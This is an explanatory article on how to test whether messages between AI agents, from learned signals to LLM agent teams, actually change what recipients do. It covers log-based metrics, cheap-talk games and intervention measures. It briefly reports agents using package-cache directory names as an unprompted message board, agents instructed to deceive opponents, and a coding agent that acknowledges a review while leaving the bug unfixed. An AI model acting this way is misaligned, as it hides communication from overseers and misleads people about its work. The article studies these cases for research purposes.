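# Testing whether messages between AI agents change what the recipients do

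## What it means for a message to change what its recipient does

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model (LLM), that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code, searching files or making moves in a game. Developers often put several agents to work on one task, and the agents exchange messages to propose answers, criticise drafts, ask for data and hand over finished work. Some agents do this without being asked. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, report that in July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI used directory names in a shared package cache as a message board, on which roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Anyone who reads such messages to find out why the agents acted as they did is assuming that the messages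 influenced the actions. If they did not, the reader may find a convincing explanation of the behaviour in the messages, but it will name the wrong cause.

Suppose that one agent writes a billing program and another reviews it. The reviewer points out that a loop stops one item too early, so the last customer in the file never gets an invoice. The coding agent thanks the reviewer for the good catch and resubmits the program with the loop unchanged. The log contains a correction, an acknowledgement and a new submission, which looks like successful teamwork. Someone would have to compare the two versions of the code to see that the loop was never fixed.

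Here the reviewer is the sender, the coding agent is the receiver, and the review is the message. In an intervention, an experimenter replaces or removes the message while keeping everything else the receiver gets the same.

Something like the invoice case does happen. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classifies 3,211 multi-round debates between language models that ended in a wrong answer. One of its labels is "correction ignored", and failures of recovery or correction in general appeared in 94.9% of the debates. The corpus includes short coding exercises but no software-development teams, so these debates are similar to the invoice case but not instances of it. An earlier study of 1,642 records of agent teams, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), gives a figure of only 1.9% for "ignored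 other agent's input", against 13.2% for a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action. The two studies cover different systems and define their categories differently, so the percentages do not contradict each other. But the coding agent above could fit either of Cemri and colleagues' labels, and the transcript alone is not enough to tell which.

An agent that leaves its code unchanged after a review may have considered the review and rejected it. In *GenoMAS* (2025), for example, a system in which agents write programs to analyse genetic data, the coding agent's prompt includes a warning that reviewers are sometimes wrong and an instruction to "retain the original code" where it does not agree with them.

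### Four questions

Much of the confusion comes from treating four questions about a message as one: whether it carries information, whether the receiver responds to it, whether that response depends on what the message says or only on its arrival, and whether the response improves the outcome.

The terms "positive signalling" and "positive listening" come from research on agents that develop their own signals while learning to play games. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) define positive signalling as an agent's messages depending statistically on what it has observed or on what it does. Positive listening occurs when at least one message would make the receiver behave differently than an empty message would. For agents that write prose, it helps to widen this second definition a little, to cover any case where the receiver would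 behave differently if the message were different or absent. Lowe and colleagues admit that their definitions are loose and that most agents with a channel between them will meet both to some degree, so it is more useful to measure that degree.

Signalling does not imply listening. An informative review has no effect if the coding agent would have resubmitted the same program whatever the review contained. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in their survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, that a receiver may be ignoring the sender's messages however informative they are. Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages were informative but had no effect on the recipients.

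An agent can listen to a message without responding to its content. Suppose a coding agent rereads its program whenever it receives a review, and finds the faulty loop by itself on the second reading. A review of somebody else's program would have worked just as well. This is the presence effect, the change caused by receiving any message of the usual kind instead of none. The content effect is the change caused by what a particular message says, measured against a comparable message with different content.

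Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, measured the effect of receiving a message separately from the effect of its content. They studied pairs of language models in which the sender passes on its internal numerical states instead of text. The receiver got either no message, a message generated from the problem at hand, or a message generated from a different problem in the same test set. On competition mathematics problems, the message about the right problem raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 15 percentage points, and the message about a different problem raised it by 8.33. More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on the sender having worked on the right problem. This split is rough, because the test used only 60 problems and the 95% interval for the remaining 6.67 points runs from 0.42 to 12.50. On school-level word problems, a message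 about a different problem lowered the same model's accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content recovered 5.17 of them.

An agent can respond to a message's content without producing a better result. A reviewer can mistakenly report a bug in a correct loop, and a coding agent that follows the review will then break the loop. A review may also ask only for variables to be renamed, in which case the agent changes the program as asked but the program produces the same invoices as before.

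Outcomes are what most people care about and the easiest thing to measure, so it is easy to skip the other questions. Eichhorn and colleagues gave groups of five identical agents a set of hidden mathematical functions to fit, with and without a shared message board that nobody told them to use. Of the 13 models they tested, three improved substantially with the board. Argon 4, a Google model, gained the most, with its mean score rising from 0.629 to 0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing zero earns 0.5. Several others posted messages but gained little or nothing, and the scores don't show why. Agents had to call up the posts to receive them, so they may never have read some messages. They may have read others without using them, or used them without doing any better.

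A receiver can also act on comments that the sender generated at random, which is listening without signalling. The presence effect alone can improve an outcome.

### Decorative, redundant and harmful messages

A message is decorative if it carries information or reads as an argument, but its content does not change what the receiver does. A decorative message can still have a presence effect, where receiving a message changes what the receiver does, whatever its content. For example, a review that only prompts a second look is decorative if any other review would have done the same.

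A message's effect on its recipient is also specific to that message and situation, whereas positive listening is a disposition of the receiver. Under the *GenoMAS* prompt, for example, a coding agent that rejects a bad suggestion might have accepted a good one, so an experimenter who tried only the bad suggestion could wrongly conclude that the agent ignores reviews.

A redundant message is true but contains only information the receiver already has. If the coding agent has just read a test report that identifies the faulty loop, it will repair the loop with or without the review, so deleting the review changes nothing. To distinguish a redundant review from an ignored one, the experimenter can remove the test report and see whether the review now makes a difference, or replace the review with one that contradicts the report. A receiver that uses reviews should respond to the review in at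 least one of these tests, though one that trusts its own test report more than any reviewer may do so only when the report is removed. Redundancy is a plausible reason for messages having no effect, and Lowe and colleagues partly attributed their agents' lack of response to it.

Zhang and Emu add a subtler case, in which the receiver does not yet have the information but could have produced it unaided. They compare the sender's message with one the receiver generates for itself using the same amount of computation. On the word problems, the sender's message improved results by 5.17 points over a message about another problem. Compared with the receiver's own message, it did an estimated 2 points worse, with an interval that includes zero. The content was useful, but these results give no evidence that a separate agent was needed to supply it.

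Harmful messages, unlike decorative ones, change what the recipient does, but for the worse. In Pitre and colleagues' debates on ethical questions, a majority that began with the correct answer ended with a wrong one in 12.25% of cases, while a majority that began with a wrong answer ended with the correct one in 3.25%. These figures do not isolate the effect of any single message, and some models might have changed their answers on a second attempt anyway. Still, they are a reason not to treat influence as good in itself, since agents that completely ignored each other would avoid this kind of harm.

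### Observing a message and setting it

The usual measure of whether a message and an action go together is mutual information: how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For messages *m* and actions *a* it is

$$I(M;A) = \sum_{m,a} p(m,a)\,\log \frac{p(m,a)}{p(m)\,p(a)}$$

*p(m,a)* is how often the message and the action occur together, and *p(m)p(a)* is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the sum is also 0. With two messages and two actions, each occurring half the time, the mutual information is one bit (with logarithms to base 2) if the message always matches the action, which is the maximum possible here. If it matches in 80% of cases, the mutual information is about 0.28 bits.

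Mutual information is symmetric and doesn't measure causation. Suppose a program fails its tests in half of all runs, and the reviewer and the coding agent both see the test report. When the tests fail, the reviewer writes "fix the loop" and the coding agent fixes the loop. When they pass, the reviewer writes "looks fine" and the coding agent leaves the code alone. Reviews and actions match perfectly in the log, so their mutual information is one bit. But the test report alone is enough to explain everything the coding agent did, so the agent may never have looked at a review.

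To find out, somebody has to set the message and not merely observe it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this, the do-operator. What matters for a receiver is whether

$$P(A=a \mid \mathrm{do}(M=m))$$

changes with *m*. This is the probability of the action when an experimenter fixes the message at *m*, and it can differ from *P(A=a | M=m)*, the probability of the action in those cases where the sender happened to send *m*. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* illustrates the gap with stained fingers and lung cancer. Stained fingers predict the disease because they are a sign of smoking, but scrubbing them clean does nothing for the risk. *Causality, mediation and time* describes Pearl's idea as a kind of surgery: the intervention cuts the arrow that leads into a variable and leaves the rest of the system as it was.

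In the example, the surgery cuts the link between the test report and the review. The experimenter delivers "fix the loop" in every run, whether the tests passed or failed. If the coding agent reads only the test report, it will fix the loop in half of the runs, and it will do the same when every review is "looks fine". The probabilities of a fix, which were 1 and 0 in the observed runs, are then both one half under intervention, so the review has no effect.

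Language models make this kind of intervention fairly easy, because an experimenter can edit the text that a model receives and run it again. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) did this for 38,400 decisions by agents playing a game in pairs. For each decision, the experimenters kept the instructions and earlier conversation and inserted one of two standard messages from the partner. They combined each message with both versions of a line reporting which move the partner had made, so that they could separate the effect of the message from the effect of the reported move.

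### Why ignoring every message can be stable

A recipient that ignores a message may be working correctly, as economists have shown in studies of cheap talk, meaning communication that does not itself affect anyone's payoff. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a better-informed sender sends a signal to a receiver, whose action then determines both sides' payoffs. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the signal is, in a sense, more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

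*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a simpler example. A company, Rayco, is hiring Sally for either a demanding or an undemanding job. She knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco considers the two equally likely. Each cell gives Sally's payoff and then Rayco's.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

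Sally and Rayco want the same match between ability and job, so Sally has no reason to lie. If she tells the truth and Rayco believes her, Rayco's expected payoff is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. But there is another equilibrium, in which Sally's words bear no relation to her ability and Rayco does best to ignore them. Rayco then relies on its prior beliefs and gives her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. As long as Rayco ignores her, Sally gains nothing by making her words informative. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin note that one always exists, even here, where it leaves both parties worse off. When one side's gain is the other's loss, no equilibrium is better for either side than babbling, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

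Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd as a prediction for Sally and Rayco, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then decide whether to believe them. This objection applies more readily to language models, which come with a shared language, than to agents that learn to signal from scratch. Lazaridou and Baroni explain that these agents' symbols have no meaning at first, and that a receiver that gets only noise early in training has little reason to start attending to it.

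The invoice case is not quite babbling, though, because the reviewer's message was accurate and messages in a babbling equilibrium are empty. If a message contains something the receiver needs and does not have, ignoring it is not the best response, so the situation is not an equilibrium. The receiver may ignore an informative message because it already knows the content, or because the sender is wrong so often that its advice is not worth taking. Otherwise the receiver is choosing badly, and there may be nothing to correct it when the models' weights are fixed, as they usually are once a system is in use.

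Researchers have looked for such effects in four settings. In games, trained agents invent their own signals as they learn to earn reward. In peer debate, language models exchange answers and arguments and then revise their own answers, so every agent is both sender and receiver. In agent pipelines, agents pass work and comments along a chain, as the reviewer and the coding agent do. In judged debate, which some researchers propose as a way for people to oversee AI systems, models argue before a human or AI judge, who is the receiver whose behaviour matters.

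## Measures computed from logs, and why they mislead

Most multi-agent systems keep a record of messages and actions, so the easiest way to look for influence is to compute a measure from that record, without running the agents again. Researchers who study learned signals have devised several such measures, most of which describe only the sender. The main exception, instantaneous coordination, can be high even when the receiver never reads a message, and zero even when the receiver acts on every message.

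### Measures of the sender's messages

Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's messages and its own next actions. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues introduced it in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) as a score scaled from 0 to 1. Lowe and colleagues use the unscaled version, which is the sum *I(M;A)* from the previous section with *a* as the sender's own next action. To estimate *p(m,a)*, a researcher counts the episodes in which the agent sent *m* and then did *a*, and divides by the total number of episodes.

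Suppose that a sender has two actions, takes each of them half the time, and names the action it is about to take in 90% of its messages. The two matching combinations then have a probability of 0.45 each and the two mismatched ones 0.05 each. If messages and actions were unrelated, all four would have a probability of 0.25. With natural logarithms, the sum is

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

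A nat is about 1.44 bits, and the maximum here is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A sender that named the wrong action 90% of the time would also score 0.37, because mutual information measures how well the messages predict the actions, regardless of whether the messages are true.

Speaker consistency detects only messages about the sender's next move, so an agent that accurately reports what it saw three steps ago may score zero. An agent that always takes the same action will also score zero, because its actions never vary with its messages.

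Context independence measures whether each symbol keeps one meaning across situations. It comes from Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*. In their game, a speaker sees which coloured blocks a listener should collect, paint or deliver on a small grid, and sends it a string of symbols. The concepts *c* are the colours, the numbers of blocks and the types of task:

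$$CI = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c} p(m^c \mid c)\;p(c \mid m^c), \qquad m^c = \arg\max_{m}\, p(c \mid m)$$

For each concept, *m^c* is the symbol that most strongly indicates it. The formula multiplies two frequencies, how often the sender uses that symbol when the concept applies and how often the concept applies when the sender uses that symbol, then averages the products over all concepts. A perfect one-to-one code scores 1. The measure penalises synonyms, so a sender that alternates between two words for red and two words for blue scores only 0.5, even though every message identifies the colour. The researcher also has to list the concepts in advance, which is easier for coloured blocks than for a code review.

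Message entropy measures how varied a sender's messages are in a given situation *x*:

$$H(M \mid x) = -\sum_{m} p(m \mid x)\,\log p(m \mid x)$$

Low entropy means that the sender nearly always uses the same message in that situation. This is not enough to show a settled code, because an agent that sends the same message in every situation has zero entropy and conveys nothing. Lowe and colleagues therefore consider entropy useful for diagnosing an agent's behaviour but unsuitable as a metric of communication. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) describes a variant, 1 − *H(M|F)/H(M)*, that compares the variety of messages within situations with the variety overall, where *F* is the features of the situation. This is the mutual information between features and messages, divided by the entropy of the messages.

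*Interaction Theater* (2026) pools all the words a language-model agent has used in its comments on different posts and computes the entropy of their frequencies. It also compresses pairs of the agent's comments together to measure how much text they share. These measures can identify an agent that pastes the same template everywhere, but an agent that writes something new each time may still have no effect on anyone.

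None of the formulas so far contains the receiver's behaviour, so no score on them, however high, is evidence that the receiver listened.

### Instantaneous coordination

Jaques and colleagues also proposed a measure that does include the receiver. Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one agent's message and another agent's next action:

$$IC = I(m^{k}_{t}\,;\,a^{j}_{t+1})$$

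Agent *k* sends the message at step *t*, and agent *j* acts at the next step. The sum is the same as for speaker consistency, with the receiver's action in place of the sender's, and the counts again come from all episodes pooled.

In the earlier case, the reviewer and the coding agent both see a test report, the tests fail in half of all runs, and the review always agrees with the report. If the coding agent acts on the report in 90% of runs, its action also matches the review in 90% of runs, even if it never opens the review. The four combinations of review and action have the same probabilities as in the calculation above, so instantaneous coordination is still 0.37 nats.

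A different coding agent, which never opens the report and follows the review in 90% of runs, would produce exactly the same log. Logging the test report too doesn't help, because the review always matches it. If the reviewer sometimes made mistakes, we could tell the two agents apart by looking at runs in which the review and report disagreed, but only if the log also included everything else that both the reviewer and the coding agent had seen.

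Since the action comes after the message, if the two are statistically dependent, and not just by chance, then either the message affected the action or something else affected both. Instantaneous coordination cannot distinguish these cases, so it is not generally sufficient to show positive listening, although Lowe and colleagues mark it as sufficient in the table that summarises their recommendations. The coding agent that reads only the test report is a counterexample. The measure would be sufficient if the receiver had no other access to whatever shaped the message. This is nearly true in the game designed by Bogin and colleagues, where only the speaker sees the goal, but in the games that Lowe and colleagues used, both agents see all the payoffs. Lowe and colleagues do warn in their text that listening is difficult to detect by observation without intervention.

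*Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) instead lists instantaneous coordination among the measures of signalling. That classification is wrong too, because a receiver that obeys random messages produces a high value. The measure is still used to gauge influence. For example, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) estimates the "behavioral impacts" of messages from the mutual information between a message and the receiver's action.

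A measure computed from logs can also miss influence that exists. Lowe and colleagues describe a game in which the payoffs change at random every round and agent 1 always truthfully announces its next action. Agent 2 sees the payoffs and the announcement, then picks the best response. Instantaneous coordination is zero in expectation, even though agent 2 relies on the message every round.

To see why, suppose there are only two games, both equally common. In the first, agent 2 earns more by copying agent 1, and in the second by doing the opposite. When agent 1 announces action 1, agent 2 therefore plays action 1 in the first game and action 2 in the second. In the pooled log, each combination of announcement and response occurs a quarter of the time, as it would if the two were unrelated. Within either game alone, the mutual information is at its maximum of 0.69 nats. A researcher could find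 this by splitting the log by game, but only because there are just two games here. When the payoffs come from a continuous distribution, no game repeats, so each one contributes only one message and one response.

Pooling can also hide occasional listening. Jaques and colleagues rewarded some of their agents for influencing others, and found that an agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Instantaneous coordination among these agents was high only when measured at moments of at least average influence. To identify those moments, the researchers had to calculate how the receiver would have responded to other messages, and the log does not contain those responses. They also point out that instantaneous coordination spans only two consecutive steps, so it cannot detect a message that takes several symbols to send and affects the receiver only once it is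 complete.

### Reading transcripts

Researchers often read the messages alongside the situations in which agents sent them, without using a formula. Lowe and colleagues found this as common as measuring reward. They note that it usually tests only signalling, because it does not examine how a message changes what the other agent does.

A transcript that includes the receiver's response can look like evidence that the receiver listened. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had pairs of agents running on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player in this game gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The software reversed each chosen action with 10% probability, so a player could not be sure that a defection was deliberate. In one game, both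 agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One of them wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

This may have been a successful repair, but agents with the same neutral instructions also returned to cooperation in games without any messages. After a mutual defection, they did so with a probability of 0.09, compared with 0.22 when they could communicate. If the two sets of games are otherwise comparable, roughly four in ten of the recoveries in the games with messages would have happened anyway, and a reader can't tell from a single game's transcript whether its recovery was one of them. The difference between 0.09 and 0.22 also doesn't isolate the effect of receiving a message, because the agents in the silent games didn't write messages either, and their prompt included an extra sentence telling them that they could not communicate.

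Sorting many transcripts into failure categories, or counting how often receivers say they agree, gives more of the same kind of evidence.

### Messages that predicted actions but had no effect

Lowe and colleagues showed with trained agents that messages can appear influential in a log even when they have no effect on the recipient. Two agents played one-round games in which each had a payoff table giving its reward for every pair of actions. Both agents could see both tables, and their interests partly overlapped and partly conflicted. Depending on the game, each agent had two actions and four possible messages, four actions and six messages, or eight actions and ten messages. One agent, chosen at random, sent a message, the other replied, and then both acted at the same time. Each agent was a small neural network with two shared layers and separate outputs for the action and the message,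 and it learned by trial and error over 250,000 games.

When the payoffs stayed the same in every game, the agents did not learn to signal. Speaker consistency was zero in the prisoner's dilemma and at most 0.015 in any of the fixed games. The researchers then drew new payoffs for each game, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, to make it harder for each agent to predict the other.

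Now the agents appeared to communicate. In test games with two actions, speaker consistency was 0.187, compared with 0.001 for agents that sent random messages. Context independence was also higher (0.408 compared with 0.137), and message entropy was lower (1.116 compared with 1.386). The larger games showed the same pattern. When the researchers plotted the behaviour of one trained pair, they could see one agent clearly signalling its next action. It had a plausible reason to do so, since each agent could benefit from knowing what the other was about to do.

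To test this explanation, they trained new agents with scrambled messages. Each agent still chose a message, but the other agent received one drawn at random in its place. The chosen messages therefore could not affect anybody's behaviour or learning. The researchers measured speaker consistency between each agent's actions and the messages it had chosen, over the last 10,000 games of training:

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
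|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for acting and messaging | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The value of 0.202 is about what a two-valued message would score if it matched the action 81% of the time. Scrambling the messages made almost no difference to it, and the differences in the larger games are smaller than the standard errors. The agents' rewards hardly changed either. They averaged 1.43, 1.63 and 1.12 in the three sizes of game with normal delivery, and 1.42, 1.60 and 1.13 with scrambled messages. Causal influence of communication (CIC), an intervention measure that Lowe and colleagues proposed, also indicated that changing a message had no effect on the other agent's action in the great majority of games.

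The network's design caused the correlation. For the agent to choose an action, the last shared layer has to arrange its inputs so that linear boundaries separate games that call for different actions. The message output reads from the same layer and also draws linear boundaries, and any such boundaries are likely to line up to some extent with the intended action. Messages and actions therefore become correlated even if the agent never learns anything about messaging. This explains the third row of the table, where the message output kept its random initial weights.

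Giving each agent a separate network for its messages removed the shared layer and most of the correlation. The paper says that speaker consistency "completely disappears" in this condition, but about a quarter of it remained in the four-action games. Plots of the networks' internal activity support the explanation, because they show games separated by the agent's action in the last layer of the shared network but not in the last layer of the separate messaging network.

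The receiver could have used even an accidental correlation, so the researchers checked why the agents did not. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict an opponent's action from either the inputs an agent received or the last hidden layer of its network. Leaving out the opponent's message did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy. The messages were redundant because an agent could work out its opponent's likely action from the payoffs, which it could already see.

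The pattern also appeared with a different learning algorithm and agents that remembered the previous five rounds. Speaker consistency in these repeated games was 0.169, 0.130 and 0.269 with normal delivery; 0.195, 0.127 and 0.208 with scrambled messages; and below 0.02 with separate networks.

Lowe and colleagues conjecture that this failure could occur wherever actions and messages come from shared layers. They do not claim that it is common, and say that they wanted researchers to check what their metrics measure. Language models do have shared layers, since one network produces both an agent's messages and its actions, but results from small networks playing matrix games are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in language models. The shared-observation problem does not depend on the network, and agents that work from the same prompt and files are heavily exposed to it.

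### Language-model agents

Several recent measures apply similar ideas to language models. Tirapongprasert and colleagues compute a form of speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, given the players' most recent actions. It was 0.50 bits for agents told not to exploit others, 0.49 for neutral agents and 0.02 for agents told to deceive. A liar that always did the opposite of what it promised would get a high score, although the authors take a value near zero as a sign of lying. The deceptive agents scored low because they usually promised to cooperate whatever they did next, in 89% of the cases where they then defected and 75% of those where they cooperated. None of these figures measures how the agent that received the promises responded.

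Zhang and Emu estimated how much the numerical messages they studied reveal about whether the sender's answer was correct. They state that this score measures what a message encodes and does not show that the receiver uses it.

Semantic transfer entropy, from Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, does involve the receiver. It measures how much better a language model can predict what speaker *X* says next when it can see what speaker *Y* said before:

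$$STE_{Y\to X} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(X \mid X^-,Y^-,Z^-) - \log p(X \mid X^-,Z^-)\right]$$

*X⁻* and *Y⁻* are the two speakers' earlier messages, and *Z⁻* is everything said by others. The authors tested the measure on 3,000 dialogues written by GPT-5-nano, in which each speaker was either flexible or rigid in its thinking. Flexible speakers' messages were more useful for predicting the reply, scoring 0.52 against 0.46 for rigid speakers' messages. The effect was small (0.18 standard deviations) in dialogues that paired a flexible speaker with a rigid one.

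To calculate the second term, the researchers block Llama 3.2 3B's access to *Y*'s messages. This does not intervene on the dialogue itself, because the model analyses the finished text and took no part in producing it. Suppose that *X* and *Y* both work from the same briefing document and *X* never reads what *Y* writes. If the analysing model has not seen the briefing, *Y*'s messages will still help it to predict *X*'s, because they contain information from the briefing. Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that a causal reading requires, among other things, that no hidden factor such as a shared context or topic drives both speakers' language, and that otherwise the measure shows only predictive coupling.

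Other measures describe a whole group. Time-delayed mutual information is the mutual information between the state of a system now and its state some steps later. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses it to test whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. One of his tests is

$$S = I(V_t\,;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}\,;V_{t+1})$$

*V* is a quantity describing the group, and *X_k* is the behaviour of agent *k*. A positive value means that the group's state predicts its next state better than the sum of the agents' separate contributions does. Riedl calls this synergy.

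He ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents on a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group succeeded when the numbers added up to a hidden target. Here *V* is the group's error. Synergy was significantly above zero under all three sets of instructions he tried. Only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce, so the overall result depends on tests that combine the groups.

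The agents in these groups exchanged no messages. They did not see one another's guesses or know how many others there were, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Their guesses could affect one another through this feedback, which they all received at once. If the same agents had had a chat channel and ignored it, the synergy could have been just as high. A positive synergy value is therefore not evidence that messages influenced any agent.

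Riedl compares his results with shuffled data, which is a good safeguard against chance. In one version he shifts the agents' records in time relative to one another, which keeps each agent's own pattern of behaviour but breaks its alignment with the others. This kind of shuffle does not rule out the possibility that the agents were all responding to a shared cue, because it also breaks each agent's alignment with the cue. Riedl claims no causal direction beyond the order of events.

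In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) advise researchers to show that a finding does not come from shared cues in the experiment or from each agent's tendency to repeat itself. They also warn that synergy in observed data is not the same as synergy under intervention. For a causal claim, they recommend randomising the feature thought to be responsible, for example by removing a component or changing a prompt. To test whether a message changed what its recipient did, researchers would therefore randomise the message.

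## Changing the message and measuring the recipient's response

Causal influence of communication (CIC), the intervention measure that Lowe and colleagues proposed, expresses as a number how much a receiver's behaviour changes when an experimenter changes the message. Jaques and colleagues developed a variant at about the same time. For a small trained network, the calculation goes like this:

1. Fix a situation, meaning everything the receiver gets apart from the message.
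2. Give the receiver every possible message in turn, and record the probability of each of its actions.
3. Average these probabilities over the messages, counting each message in proportion to how often the sender would send it in that situation.
4. Measure how far the probabilities after each message are from this average, and average the distances with the same weights.
5. Repeat for many situations and take the mean.

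In symbols, for *T* situations *s*,

$$CIC = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s}\sum_{m} p(m\mid s)\sum_{a} p(a\mid s,\mathrm{do}(m))\,\log\frac{p(a\mid s,\mathrm{do}(m))}{\bar p(a\mid s)}$$

where *p̄(a|s)* is the average from step 3. The sum over actions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when the two are the same. Within a single situation, CIC is a mutual information, like instantaneous coordination, but the experimenter sets the messages and calculates a value for each situation before averaging, instead of pooling all the episodes.

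Suppose that two warehouse robots can each go to the left or the right aisle. To lift a crate they need to be in the same aisle, and to search for one they should split up. Both robots know which job it is. One of them announces its aisle, choosing left and right equally often, and the other usually responds sensibly:

| Job | Probability of going left after "right" | Probability of going left after "left" |
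|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Searching | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In either job the receiver goes left half the time on average. The divergence from that average is the same after either message:

$$0.7\,\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\,\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.236 - 0.153 \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

CIC is therefore about 0.08 nats, both in each job and overall. Now suppose a researcher has only a log in which the two jobs are equally common. The receiver goes left in half of the episodes with the message "left" and in half of those with "right", so instantaneous coordination is zero.

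A small value in nats can correspond to quite a large change in behaviour. Here the message shifts the receiver's behaviour by 40 percentage points, yet the value of 0.08 nats is only 12% of the maximum of 0.69.

### Values in the matrix games

Lowe and colleagues calculated CIC for the agents whose messages predicted their actions but made no difference to their rewards:

| Actions | Possible messages | Floor | Average CIC | Average minus floor | Games within 2% of the floor |
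|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

The floor is the value when changing the message has no effect on the action. For mutual information it should be zero, but the published floors are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of possible messages. The paper does not explain this. An extra factor equal to the number of messages, left inside the logarithm, would add exactly these amounts. Only the distance from the floor is informative. Comparing the raw averages would be misleading because they are highest in the largest games, where messages had the least effect.

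The 2% margin also widens with the floor, from 0.028 nats in the smallest games to 0.046 in the largest, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. In about one in ten of the two-action games, the message had an effect larger than the margin. The average effect in those games can't have been more than about 0.2 nats, or the overall average would have been higher. These agents sometimes responded to messages, but they earned just as much when the researchers scrambled the messages.

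Lowe and colleagues also examined the weights connecting the message to the first layer of the receiver's network. If these are all zero, the message cannot affect anything. In the trained agents they were about as large as the weights for the payoffs, even though the messages had almost no effect. Nonzero weights therefore don't show that the receiver is listening.

### Training agents to influence and to listen

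Jaques and colleagues used causal influence as a reward. At each step, the sender earns

$$c = \sum_{j} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a^{j}\mid m, s^{j})\;\big\|\;p(a^{j}\mid s^{j})\,\big]$$

where *m* is the message it sent and *j* runs over the other agents. This is the distance from step 4, but only for the message that the sender actually chose. Averaged over messages, it gives the mutual information again. For a single message it can be much higher or lower than the average. Suppose the first robot said "right" in 90% of lifting jobs. The second would then go left with an average probability of 0.34, and the usual message would earn only 0.004 nats, while the rare message "left" would earn 0.27.

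The researchers tested this reward in two games in which five agents earn points by collecting apples. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and agents can't harvest while cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. Each agent's network had one output for actions, trained only on the reward for apples, and another for messages, trained on the rewards for both apples and influence. In *Cleanup*, the best results came from giving the message output no reward for apples.

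The influence-trained agents collected 166 points as a group in *Cleanup* and 951 in *Harvest*, compared with 89 and 485 for standard agents. In a fairer comparison, they also learned faster than agents that had the same message channel but no influence reward, and were ahead of them for most of the training. Each result comes from the best settings found in a search, with five random seeds, and the researchers left out *Harvest* runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples.

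Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages has to be useful to the receiver. The receiver's actions are rewarded only for apples, so it has no reason to respond to a message that doesn't help it get any. They found that agents that responded more to messages also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest* across 100 training conditions. But some of those conditions may have produced better learners, which would collect more apples and make more use of messages. They also point out that their agents met repeatedly, so a sender that lied would lose its influence. That may not hold for agents that meet once.

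The reward did not help everywhere. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried it in two other games and saw no significant gain. They suggest that the sender can maximise its influence over a given receiver without its messages having any relation to what it has seen. Their own method changes the training of both agents. The sender gets an extra incentive to vary its messages overall while keeping them fairly predictable from what it has observed. The receiver gets an incentive to act differently from how it would act without messages:

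$$L = -\sum_{a}\big|\,\pi(a\mid x) - \bar\pi(a\mid x')\,\big|$$

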